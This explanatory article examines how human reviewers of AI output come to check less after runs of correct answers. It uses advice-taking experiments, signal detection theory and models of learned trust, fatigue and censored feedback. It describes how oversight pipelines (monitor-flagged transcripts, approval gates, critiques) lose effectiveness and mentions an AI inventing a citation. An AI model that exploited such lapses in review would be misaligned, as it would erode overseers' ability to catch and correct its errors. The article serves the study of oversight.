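# How reviewers' reliance on AI advice changes after early successes, and what it means for human oversight

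## Reviewers, advice and how reliance is measured

Human oversight of AI means having people check what an AI system produces or proposes, usually before it takes effect. How well it works depends on how closely those people look, which can change with experience. Someone who has approved two hundred good answers from one system may read the next less carefully than the first, and may miss an error as a result. Researchers call acting on advice "reliance". They studied it for decades with human advisors and automated machinery before applying the same methods to language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

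Discussions of oversight tend to conflate several causes of poor checking. A reviewer may have learned to trust the system because of its good record. She may still be checking but miss errors because they are rare. Or she may be tired, which is unrelated to the system's record. A remedy for one of these causes may not help with the others. People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring advice that would have improved their decisions, so a reviewer who relies more on an AI over time may be correcting that mistake.

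### Where people review AI work

Some review happens while a model is still in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. If a rater approves a confident wrong answer, the damage goes beyond that one decision, because training then rewards similar answers.

A model's answer is hard to rate when it is a long summary or a program. Developers can give the rater a critique, in which a second model lists flaws in the first model's work. Critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and model-written code, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), though the critiques sometimes report flaws that don't exist. Developers can also use debate, where two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner, in the hope that spotting a bad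 argument takes less skill than finding the right answer.

Once a model is in use, programmers review the code written by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps using software tools. At the leading AI companies, people now see only a small fraction of this work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) draws on Anthropic's public reporting, in which AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and people review about 50 of them. OpenAI's reporting implies that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding runs went to review.

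Agents can also pause before an action, such as sending a payment or deleting a file, until a person approves or refuses it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if those approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than company policy allows.

Critique and debate are forms of scalable oversight, which helps people supervise AI systems whose work they could not fully check unaided. Most of this help comes from other AI, so reviewers often end up depending on AI advice. A reviewer who cannot verify a long program herself has to decide how far to believe the critique of it. If a monitor picks the transcripts she reads, she depends on the monitor before she starts reading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the usual position of such a reviewer, who sees answers from an AI she knows is usually right and sometimes wrong. A legal requirement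 for human review does not change her position, and *READY or Not* (2026) warns that mandated oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking.

AI advice can strongly influence a reviewer's judgment. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), people reviewed AI-made product advertisements. When reviewers could see an AI checker's findings, most of them marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Reviewers who couldn't see the findings marked it as wrong in 26% of scenes on average. Reviewers accepted 75% of the checker's findings about products, although only 46% of those findings agreed with labels that people had made without seeing them. Only two people reviewed the ads with the findings hidden, one of them new to the ads, and they may have missed real faults. Still, the gap is large, and it suggests that relying on an AI can lead reviewers to reject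 too much rather than approve too much.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Most of what psychologists know about advice comes from one experimental design. The judge makes the decision, and the advisor, a person or system, recommends an answer. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) describes a typical version. Students estimated the distance between two European capitals and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw an estimate that they were told came from someone who had ranked 7th out of 100 in an earlier round, and gave a final estimate and a second confidence rating. Each student did this for 60 pairs of capitals. A computer program actually generated the advice by moving the student's first estimate up or down by between 5% and 75%, so the researchers could control exactly how far the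 advice was from that estimate.

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) used the judge-advisor design with a machine as advisor. The 89 participants used a slider to estimate the mix of blue and orange on a display, saw the machine's recommendation, answered again and then saw the true proportion. This last step is called outcome feedback. Most judge-advisor experiments leave it out, so their judges never find out whether the advisor deserves its reputation.

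The standard measure in these experiments is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a judge first says 100, receives the advice 140 and settles on 120. She has moved 20 of a possible 40, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she did not move, and 1 means she adopted the advice completely. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. Judges moved 48% of the way to the advice when the experimenters' description of the advisor suggested high quality, and 32% when it suggested low quality.

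Whether an average weight of 0.39 is too low depends on how accurate the advisor is compared with the judge. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight for the advice is the judge's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. That weight is 0.5 when the two variances are equal and 0.75 when the judge's is three times the advisor's. The average of 0.39 therefore suggests that people undervalue advice from their equals, but a weight well above 0.5 doesn't prove over-reliance if the advisor is the better estimator.

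The formula works poorly when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the first estimate is 100 and the advice is 102, a judge who ends on 103 gets a weight of 1.5, and one who ends on 99 gets −0.5. If the advice were exactly 100, the weight would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero. In the slider experiment, 26% of the weights fell outside the range from 0 to 1, which Love and colleagues attribute largely to imprecise mouse movements when the recommendation was near. Researchers usually reset such values to 0 or 1. In this dataset, doing so produced almost all of the two tall peaks at "ignored" and "adopted". It also hides judges who move away from the advice, as Bailey and colleagues note, and so biases the average upwards.

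Advice close to a person's first answer causes another problem, because it can influence them without changing that answer. When the advice was closest to their first answer, the students estimating distances kept that answer in about 80% of cases, giving a weight of zero. Yet their confidence rose most when the advice was this close. Schultze and colleagues conclude that the students used the advice as confirmation. In oversight, a reviewer whose hunch the AI confirms may stop looking, and the weight of advice would not show this influence.

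An average weight can also hide how a judge uses advice. A judge who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it the other 30% has a mean weight of 0.3, though she never moves 30% of the way toward it. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, argue that many low averages come from cases of zero weight. Their model therefore separates the choice to decline, adopt or compromise from how far a judge moves when compromising. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied this kind of model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, but people and studies varied widely, and in some studies judges declined more often than they compromised.

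If a group's mean weight rises from 0.3 to 0.5 after a run of good advice, everyone may have moved somewhat closer to the advisor, or some people may have stopped making up their own minds. The mean would be the same in both cases, but only the second looks like the start of rubber-stamping.

### Measures for yes-or-no decisions

Reviewers of AI work seldom adjust a number. They approve or reject, and for that researchers count decisions.

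| Measure | Cases it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The final decision matches the advice | All decisions |
| Switching | The judge changes her first answer to match the advice | Decisions where her first answer and the advice differed |
| Over-reliance | The judge accepts wrong advice | All wrong advice |
| Under-reliance | The judge rejects right advice | All right advice |
| Acceptance rate | The reviewer approves the item | All items |
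| Catch rate | The reviewer stops a bad item | All bad items |

Agreement is the weakest of these measures, because a judge who would have given the same answer alone counts as relying on the AI. Switching, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calculates it, avoids this problem by leaving out cases where judge and advisor agreed from the start. But it requires people to answer before they see the advice, and in ordinary work a reviewer sees the AI's output straight away. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental studies, 20 of which had people answer first. Researchers have also tested answer-first review as a remedy for over-reliance, and they class it as a "cognitive forcing" technique. Experiments that measure switching may therefore understate how much people rely on advice in ordinary work.

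Over-reliance has competing definitions. Suppose the judge's first answer is wrong, the advice gives the same wrong answer, and she keeps it. An older convention counts this as over-reliance, while a newer one excludes it because the advice didn't change her answer. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies following each convention, so the term can mean different things in different papers.

Judging a remedy requires measuring both under-reliance and over-reliance. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations from the AI made people accept its recommendations more often, whether or not the recommendations were right. Under-reliance fell but over-reliance rose, so the explanations would have looked like a success to someone who measured only under-reliance.

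When the item under review is the AI's own work, the system has in effect recommended that the reviewer approve it. Approving a bad item is then over-reliance, and the catch rate is the share of bad items not approved. These counts assume that an item is either good or bad. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that much AI output doesn't fit this division, since a user may keep one part of an answer, rewrite another and adopt the general direction without noticing. They suggest measuring how much of the text survives editing, which is a better measure of adoption than of whether the adopted part was right.

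All of these measures capture reliance, which is behaviour, rather than trust, which is an attitude people report in questionnaires. The two are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with following the AI's recommendations, which means they accounted for about 18% of the variation. A reviewer with a long queue may approve the work of a system she distrusts because she has no time to check it, and Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons other than trust that people rely on AI. So reviewers saying in a survey that they are sceptical is weak evidence that they check anything, and a rising acceptance rate is equally weak evidence that their trust has grown.

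### Two reviewers who approve 97%

Rubber-stamping means approving items in a way that hardly depends on whether they are good or bad. The acceptance rate alone can't show whether a reviewer is doing this, though companies have acceptance rates for real products, and some are very high. Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 items, 20 of which are bad, so the prevalence (the share of items under review that are bad) is 2%. Each reviewer stops 30 items and approves the other 970, so their acceptance rates are the same however many bad items each one stopped.

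| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad items stopped (of 20) | 16 | 1 |
| Good items stopped (of 980) | 14 | 29 |
| Acceptance rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 5% |
| Bad items approved | 4 | 19 |

The first reviewer approves 20% of the bad items and nearly 99% of the good ones. The second approves 95% of the bad and 97% of the good, so an item's quality makes almost no difference to her decision. She caught one bad item, while stopping 30 items at random would catch 0.6 on average. She is a rubber stamp, even though she sends back as much work as the first reviewer. A perfect reviewer would stop only the 20 bad items and have an acceptance rate of 98%, higher than either of theirs.

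The catch rate isn't enough by itself either, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies AI systems as overseers, separates how well an overseer tells good from bad from how much suspicion it needs before it objects. The same distinction applies to people. A reviewer can catch fewer errors because she has become worse at noticing them or because she now needs more suspicion before she objects.

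Outside an experiment, nobody knows which 20 items are bad. The software records acceptance rates automatically, but measuring a catch rate requires someone to establish which outputs are wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slipping known-bad outputs, called seeded errors, into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers stop. The test needs a fair number of them, because 16 catches out of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%, so a real decline could easily go unnoticed.

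When following a reviewer over time, it is also easy to see drift where there is none. Drift is a change in reliance over successive items that no change in the advisor's accuracy justifies. Suppose the AI improves, so that 2% of its output is bad instead of 10%, and the first reviewer works as before, catching 80% of bad items and wrongly stopping about 1.4% of good ones. Her acceptance rate rises from about 91% to 97%. A manager looking at a chart of that rate could mistake the rise for growing complacency.

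## What theory predicts about a reviewer who sees mostly successes

Learned trust, rare errors and fatigue can each lower the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer catches, even though the AI has not changed. Simple models show how large each effect could be and which experiments could distinguish between these effects.

### Learned trust

Suppose a reviewer starts with no idea how often an AI is wrong and treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If she checks n answers and they are all right, she should expect the next one to be wrong with probability

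expected error rate = 1 / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, estimates the chance that the AI's next answer will be wrong. The estimate is 50% before the reviewer has seen any answers, 10% after eight successes in a row and 1% after 98. The rule assumes that the AI's true error rate stays the same.

The next check is worthwhile if, on average, it saves the reviewer more time than it takes. Suppose a check takes 1 minute and catches 80% of errors, and a missed error wastes 60 minutes of her time. Checking a wrong answer then saves 0.8 × 60 = 48 minutes on average, so checking is worthwhile as long as the expected error rate is above 1/48, or about 2.1%. The expected error rate falls to 1/48 after 46 successes, and after 47, checking takes more time than it saves on average.

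That figure is somewhat low. Her checks miss a fifth of errors, so some of her "successes" may have been errors she overlooked, and allowing for this moves the stopping point from 47 to 59. Her estimate is also uncertain. After 47 real successes, there is still a 36% chance that the true error rate is above 1/48. If she expects to review thousands more answers, it is worth checking further to find out whether it is, especially as the 48th check takes only about a second more than it saves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which a worker stops only when she is 95% confident that the error rate is below break-even. The number of consecutive clean checks this requires is roughly 3 divided by the break-even rate, which is 143 here.

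Reviewers can also spend less time checking each answer instead of stopping altogether. Lijo treats checking as a search with diminishing returns, and finds that the best checking time falls with the logarithm of the error rate. As long as checking is still worthwhile, going from 10% errors to 1% therefore saves as much time as going from 1% to 0.1%. In one of Lijo's examples, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, while missing one loses 600 minutes. Combining those numbers with Laplace's rule gives a best checking time of about 20 minutes for the first answer, 11 minutes after ten successes, 4 minutes after fifty and none after 116. Most of the drop comes early, when the reviewer still has little evidence.

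People probably don't keep such careful counts. A common psychological model has trust move part of the way towards each new outcome. Let trust be the probability that the reviewer gives to the next answer being right, and suppose that misses affect her more than hits:

after a hit: new trust = trust + 0.1 × (1 − trust)

after a miss: new trust = trust − 0.3 × trust

If she starts at 0.5, ten hits in a row raise her estimate to 0.83. One miss then lowers it to 0.58, and she needs nine more hits to get back. The learning rates, 0.1 for hits and 0.3 for misses, are illustrative, though researchers have tried to measure the asymmetry in experiments on advice. Slow recovery can be rational, since a reviewer using Laplace's rule would need eleven more hits after the same history to return to her estimate from before the miss.

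In the long run, the unequal weights make this reviewer too suspicious. If the AI is right 90% of the time and she sees every outcome, her trust averages 0.75. So a learner who reacts strongly to errors will trust the AI too much only if she starts with a lucky run or misses many of its errors.

### Rare errors

Signal detection theory explains how a reviewer can also miss more errors without checking any less. Suppose each item makes her suspicious to some degree, and she stops every item above a cut-off she chooses. Bad items make her more suspicious on average, but some good items look worse than some bad ones. If she raises the cut-off, she stops fewer good items but also misses more bad ones.

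Two numbers describe her performance. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average good item and the average bad item, measured in standard deviations. It captures how well she can tell them apart. The criterion is her cut-off. Researchers estimate sensitivity from her catch rate and her false-alarm rate, which is the share of good items that she stops:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

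Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The previous section described two reviewers who both approved 97% of items. The one who caught 16 of the 20 bad items has a d′ of about 3.0, and the one who caught only one has a d′ of about 0.2.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this theory to people who oversee AI. They argue that oversight works only if people detect errors reliably, and that sensitivity to errors and the tendency to report them depend on different features of the task, the system and the person. They count unfair outputs as errors, so someone must first choose a standard of fairness. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists things that can stop an overseer from noticing a warning sign, such as a badly designed interface or too little time. A reviewer with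 those problems needs better tools, and telling her to be more suspicious would mostly produce false alarms.

The best criterion depends on how common bad items are. To keep her total costs as low as possible, a reviewer should stop an item when its level of suspicion is at least this many times likelier for a bad item than for a good one:

(share of good items / share of bad items) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

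If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 1 when half the items are bad and 49 when 2% are. For an ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2, this has a large effect:

| Prevalence | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 17% | 0.16% |

Her ability is the same in every row. When 20 of 1,000 items are bad, she catches three or four of the bad ones and wrongly stops one or two good ones, making about 18 mistakes in total. If she kept the criterion that was best when half the items were bad, she would catch 17 of the 20 bad items but stop about 155 good ones. Approving everything without looking would produce 20 mistakes, so if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, even an ideal reviewer does little better than that at this prevalence.

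In oversight, a missed error and a false alarm are rarely equally harmful. If they were, the best catch rate when 2% of cases contain errors would be 17%. It rises to 58% if a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, and to 84% if it is 49 times as harmful. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines over-reliance as using a criterion too lenient for the stakes. By that definition, a reviewer who catches 17% of errors may be doing her job well or badly, depending on how harmful a missed error is.

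People may not adjust this well. In *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) note that people in detection experiments do not easily adapt their criterion when researchers change the payoffs. If so, telling reviewers that misses are very serious may move their criterion less than it should. Visual-search experiments, in which people look for rare targets in images, have tested whether real observers behave like an ideal observer when prevalence falls.

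AI advice can also shift a person's criterion for reasons other than the rarity of errors. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no AI, some saw yes-or-no recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some had tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. The people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, and in two of the three designs with recommendations their criterion dropped further between the first ten puzzles and the last ten. The criterion did not change significantly in the groups without recommendations. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the shift. The AI's record did not vary between groups either, so the experiment can't show that growing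 trust caused the shift.

### Fatigue and habituation

Attention fades during long periods of watching for something rare, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) trace the research to 1943, when Norman Mackworth began to study why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

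*Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* calls the two main explanations overload and underload. On the overload view, watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them without stopping. On the underload view, watching is so dull that people start to respond automatically and their minds wander. On both views the cause is the time spent on the task, so a break should help even if the AI has made no errors and the reviewer still trusts it completely. If boredom is the problem, an hour of different work might help as much as an hour of rest.

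Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring, such as an approval box that looks the same every time. It can develop in someone who isn't tired, and it normally eases once the repetition stops for a while. A new format might also make the reviewer look again, even though it gives her no information about the AI.

Part of what looks like fatigue over a session could be an effect of how rare the targets are. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that if people lose sensitivity, they catch fewer targets and raise more false alarms, whereas if they become more reluctant to object, catches and false alarms both fall. Hemmerich and colleagues cite several studies in which much of the vigilance decrement looks like growing reluctance, with some lapses of attention. One possible reason is that people learn during the session how rare the targets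 are, and a break would not undo that learning.

The test also needs enough false alarms to measure a change. At 2% prevalence, the ideal reviewer stops fewer than two good items in a thousand. If that number fell to zero, we couldn't tell whether she had become more reluctant to stop items or the drop was due to chance. Skinner and Giesbrecht warn that many standard vigilance tasks have this problem, and a queue of mostly good AI output would have it too.

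### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | Why the catch rate falls | What should raise it again | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned trust | The reviewer checks this system's work less often or less thoroughly | A visible failure, or work from an unfamiliar system | A break |
| Rare errors | She wants stronger evidence before she objects | More bad items in the queue, or a higher cost for misses | A break |
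| Fatigue and habituation | Her attention fades with time or repetition | A break or a change of task | News that the AI's record is good or bad |

Learned trust and rarity are the hardest pair to separate, because an ideal reviewer uses the same estimate of the error rate to decide how long to look at an item and how much evidence to demand once she has looked. Shorter checks give her less evidence and so lower her sensitivity (d′), while a change in her criterion, the amount of evidence she demands, leaves d′ the same. Learned trust also attaches to a particular source. If a researcher gives identical items to two groups and tells one group that they come from a new system, trust in the old system should affect only the group that wasn't told this.

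Another approach is to vary the early record and keep everything after it the same. One group might see 50 good answers at the start, and another the same answers with ten errors among them. If both groups then review an identical queue, a difference between them at the start of that queue is an effect of experience, not of fatigue or the prevalence of errors in the queue. Part of the difference could still be a shift in criterion, because the first group expects fewer errors, so the researcher should also record how long people spend checking. Adding bad items to the queue is a less clean test, because if reviewers find out that the items were bad, the additions change the AI's apparent record as well as the prevalence of errors.

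Records from real work rarely allow such comparisons. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents. As these reviewers gained experience, they approved more changes and wrote fewer comments on the code. Yu and colleagues consider better-calibrated trust, workload and habituation as explanations and favour habituation, arguing that reviewers who had merely updated their trust would approve more but inspect as closely as before. But in Lijo's model, a reviewer with accurate beliefs spends less time checking as the error rate falls. Better code would also attract fewer comments. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality over time, and without one their data can't show which explanation is right.

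### Errors the reviewer never sees

The models of learned trust assume that the reviewer finds out whether each answer was right. In practice, what she finds out depends on which answers she checks. Once she starts approving answers without checking them, she stops seeing the errors that would make her cautious again.

Suppose the AI's error rate rises to 10% after she has come to trust it, and her checks still find 80% of errors. If she checks every answer, she will find an error after about 12 answers on average. If she checks one in ten, she will find one after about 125, and by then the AI will have given about a dozen wrong answers. If she checks none, she will learn of the change only when an error harms someone else and they tell her.

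She may also count an answer as a success just because no one has reported an error in it. Suppose she checks 47 answers, finds them all right, and approves the next 953 without looking. If she counts all 1,000 as successes, Laplace's rule gives an expected error rate of about 0.1%. If one error then comes to light, her estimate rises to only 0.2%, far below the 2.1% at which checking becomes worthwhile. If she had counted only the answers she checked, the same error would have raised her estimate to 4%, and she would have started checking again. Counting the unchecked answers would be justified only if she could rely on other people to report the errors she let through.

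Censored feedback can also make people trust an advisor too little. Denrell and March (2001) named this the "hot stove effect" in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Rich and Gureckis (2015) describe in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* how someone wrongly comes to believe that an option is bad, avoids it, and so never gets the information that would correct the belief.

The learning rule from earlier shows how easily this happens. Suppose an advisor is right 90% of the time, and a judge starts with trust of 0.5 and gives up on any advisor whose trust falls below 0.4. A miss on the first answer lowers her trust to 0.35, and a hit followed by a miss lowers it to 0.385. She therefore has a 19% chance of abandoning a good advisor within two answers. If she then works alone, she won't notice that it was good or that a later version is better. Denrell shows in *Adaptive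 Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even when people still sample an option they think is inferior, only less often, and that it affects most learners who update their beliefs by the rules of probability.

In the hot stove effect, people keep sampling the options they like, so they discover when they have been too optimistic. A reviewer instead checks the systems she distrusts, so she will find out if one is better than she thought, but may never find out that a system she trusts is worse. Whether people end up trusting an AI too little or too much therefore depends on whether low trust leads them to stop using it or to check its work.

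Outcome feedback removes both problems if it covers every item, including those the reviewer approved without reading and those where she ignored the AI. Laboratory experiments that show participants the right answer after every decision may therefore underestimate how long a mistaken level of trust lasts at work.

### When checking less is rational

In these examples, the reviewer relies on the AI more as she learns how accurate it is. This counts as drift because the AI's accuracy hasn't changed, but it may still be a sensible response to what she knows. Some researchers argue that much of the decline in checking is rational in this way.

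A falling catch rate can be harmless. In Lijo's model, if a worker has accurate beliefs, the bad drafts she misses make up the same share of all drafts however good the AI is, until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worth her time. In the example where each missed error counts as a loss of 600 minutes, that share is about 0.85%. She catches about 92% of the bad drafts if 10% of the AI's drafts are bad, but only 15% if 1% are bad. The finished work is equally good in both cases, and the better AI saves her time.

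Whether this suits the organisation depends on who bears the loss from a missed error. The reviewer who stops checking after 47 successes loses 60 minutes for each miss. If her employer loses 1,200 minutes from the same miss, it would want her to keep checking until she had seen 959 successes. If the whole loss falls on other people, she has no selfish reason to check even the first answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about code review, where skimming becomes rational if the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for a reviewer who means to be careful.

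Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this conflict between a worker and an institution. In their illustrative settings, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. Suppose the worker is so poor at finding errors that checking isn't worth the effort, and doing a task herself takes effort equivalent to 2.5 units. If she hands the task to the AI unchecked, she loses 1.4 units through extra failures but saves 2.5 in effort, for a net gain of 1.1. The institution loses 2.6 units through the failures and saves only 0.75, because it bears 30% of the burden of her effort. It ends up 1.85 units worse off, even though the worker has judged the AI's accuracy correctly. The paper also shows that a tiny difference in a worker's ability to find errors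 can change which way of working she chooses, so oversight may be lost suddenly.

Interviews suggest that people do make such trade-offs, though not always knowingly. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Others realised only afterwards that they had been paying less attention. One said that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". A visible failure should reduce learned trust in this way, but the remark also suggests that this person had stopped checking without deciding to.

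The argument that drift is rational also requires the reviewer's beliefs to be roughly right. Lijo calculates what happens when a worker thinks the AI is wrong a tenth as often as it really is. In the same example, she appears to save about 12 minutes a task but loses 33.5 once the additional errors are counted. If she underestimates the AI by the same factor, she loses only 7 minutes. Lijo also tested the prediction with an AI model as the reviewer. When told that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. The experiment is not direct evidence about people, but it shows that a false belief about accuracy can be enough to produce faster and worse work.

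Even an accurate belief about an AI goes out of date when a developer updates it or users give it harder tasks. Suppose a reviewer is certain that a system currently makes no errors, but with each item there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it permanently changes to being wrong 10% of the time. As before, a check takes 1 minute and a missed error loses 60. She can skip checks at first, but after 234 unchecked items, an unnoticed change is likely enough that a check is again expected to save more time than it takes. A reviewer who knows that the AI can change should therefore never stop checking permanently.

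A good record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an error that would waste 10,000 minutes, and a one-minute check would find it 80% of the time. Each check then saves an average of 8 minutes. Yet a reviewer has a 95% chance of seeing 47 answers without such an error, and a 37% chance of seeing 1,000. Based on her own experience, she would almost certainly stop checking long before she saw an error that would have justified it.

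## Experiments with advice from people and simple algorithms

Many experiments on how people respond to an advisor's record use other people as advisors, or algorithms that forecast a number or predict a choice. The researchers usually control how accurate the advisor is, so they can check whether people rely more on better advice.

### How advisors gain and lose a reputation

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. People gave advice less weight than their own opinions, which Yaniv and Kleinberger call egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own answers but not for the advisor's. Bailey and colleagues later found an average weight of 0.39, which fits this pattern.

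The studies also compared good, average and poor advisors. According to Leffrang, Bösch and Müller's *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion*, judges quickly recognised the good advisors from their performance and used more of their advice, but treated average and poor advisors much alike. Yaniv and Kleinberger conclude that an advisor may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

This asymmetry isn't necessarily a bias. If a judge uses Laplace's rule to estimate an adviser's error rate, a mistake after eight correct answers changes her estimate nine times as much as another correct answer would, because she expected the adviser to be right again.

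The order of successes and failures matters too. In the financial-advice experiment in *First Impressions Matter*, consumers followed advisers who gave good advice first more often than those who gave bad advice first. The simple learning rule in the previous section predicts the opposite, because it gives the latest outcome the most weight. Under that rule, a judge who starts with trust of 0.5 ends at 0.385 after a hit and then a miss, and at 0.415 after a miss and then a hit. Perhaps people form an opinion of an adviser early and interpret later advice to fit it, which would make early successes count for more than later ones.

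The same experiment showed that advisers can manipulate clients' opinions of them by varying the quality of their advice and the difficulty and order of the topics. An adviser might begin with good advice on easy topics, where clients can recognise it, and save bad advice for hard ones. A reviewer who first tries out an AI on questions she can answer herself could be misled in the same way, even if no one intends it.

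### Judging an advisor without knowing the right answers

At work, judges often don't find out which answers were right, but they can compare the advice with their own opinions. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, explain when this works. Suppose a judge and an advisor each choose between two options and their errors are independent. They will agree at this rate:

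agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Here a is the judge's accuracy and b is the advisor's. The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong. A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate advisor on 62% of questions, and with a 60% accurate advisor on 54%.

Agreement is therefore only a weak sign of quality. After ten answers from each, there is only a 56% chance that the better advisor will have agreed with her more often than the worse one. It takes about 100 answers from each to raise that chance to 86%. If someone told her the right answers, there would be a 78% chance after ten answers from each that the better advisor had been right more often.

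A judge can learn faster which advisor is better by paying most attention to whether they agree with the answers she feels sure of. Suppose she is confident in half of her answers and right on 90% of those, and she guesses the rest and gets 50% of them right. When she guesses, every advisor agrees with her half the time, so she learns nothing from their agreement. When she is confident, the better advisor agrees with her 74% of the time and the worse one 58%. That 16-point gap is twice the gap across all her answers.

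Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people do this. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 0.16 seconds, judged which box had more dots and rated their confidence. A virtual advisor then gave an opinion, and they answered again. The software adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time on their own. In the first experiment, 46 people each made 500 judgments, 400 of them with advice. Two of the four advisors were right 80% of the time and two were right 60%. Only half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong.

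The more accurate advisors had more influence in both groups, and feedback made no significant difference. People can therefore learn something about an advisor's quality from their own judgments alone. But the effect of accuracy was small and did not change significantly over the session. Either people did most of their learning early, or the sample was too small to show further learning.

### When judge and advisor make the same mistakes

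The formula for agreement fails if the errors are not independent. In a second experiment with another 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung varied accuracy and agreement separately. Two of the four advisors show the problem:

| | Advisor who shares the judge's errors | Advisor with different errors |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor's accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| How often the advisor agrees with the judge's first answer | 80% | 60% |
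| Share of the judge's wrong answers that the advisor endorses | 83% | 17% |
| Chance that the judge is right when the advisor agrees | 69% | 92% |

The judge is right 70% of the time before she hears any advice, so agreement from the first advisor should make her very slightly less confident, while agreement from the second should make her much more confident. But participants without feedback gave higher trust ratings to advisors who agreed with them more often, and their ratings did not depend on the advisors' accuracy. Accuracy did affect how far they changed their answers, though less than agreement did. Even participants with feedback preferred advisors who agreed with them more often to equally accurate ones who agreed less.

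A third experiment tested the role of confidence more directly. Its three advisors had the same accuracy and the same overall rate of agreement, but one agreed mainly when participants felt sure, one agreed mainly when they were unsure, and the third's agreement didn't depend on their confidence. Among the 48 participants in the analysis, those without feedback moved more towards the first advisor than towards the third. Those with feedback trusted the first advisor less than the second. The results only partly support the idea that people learn from agreement with their confident answers, because it also predicts that people without feedback would trust the second advisor least, and they did not.

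Shared errors are a particular danger when someone checks an AI's work. If a programmer misunderstands how a piece of software handles dates, and the model's code contains the same mistake, the code will look right to her and she will count it as another success. Checking more answers won't correct her view of the model, because she will misjudge the same kind of error each time.

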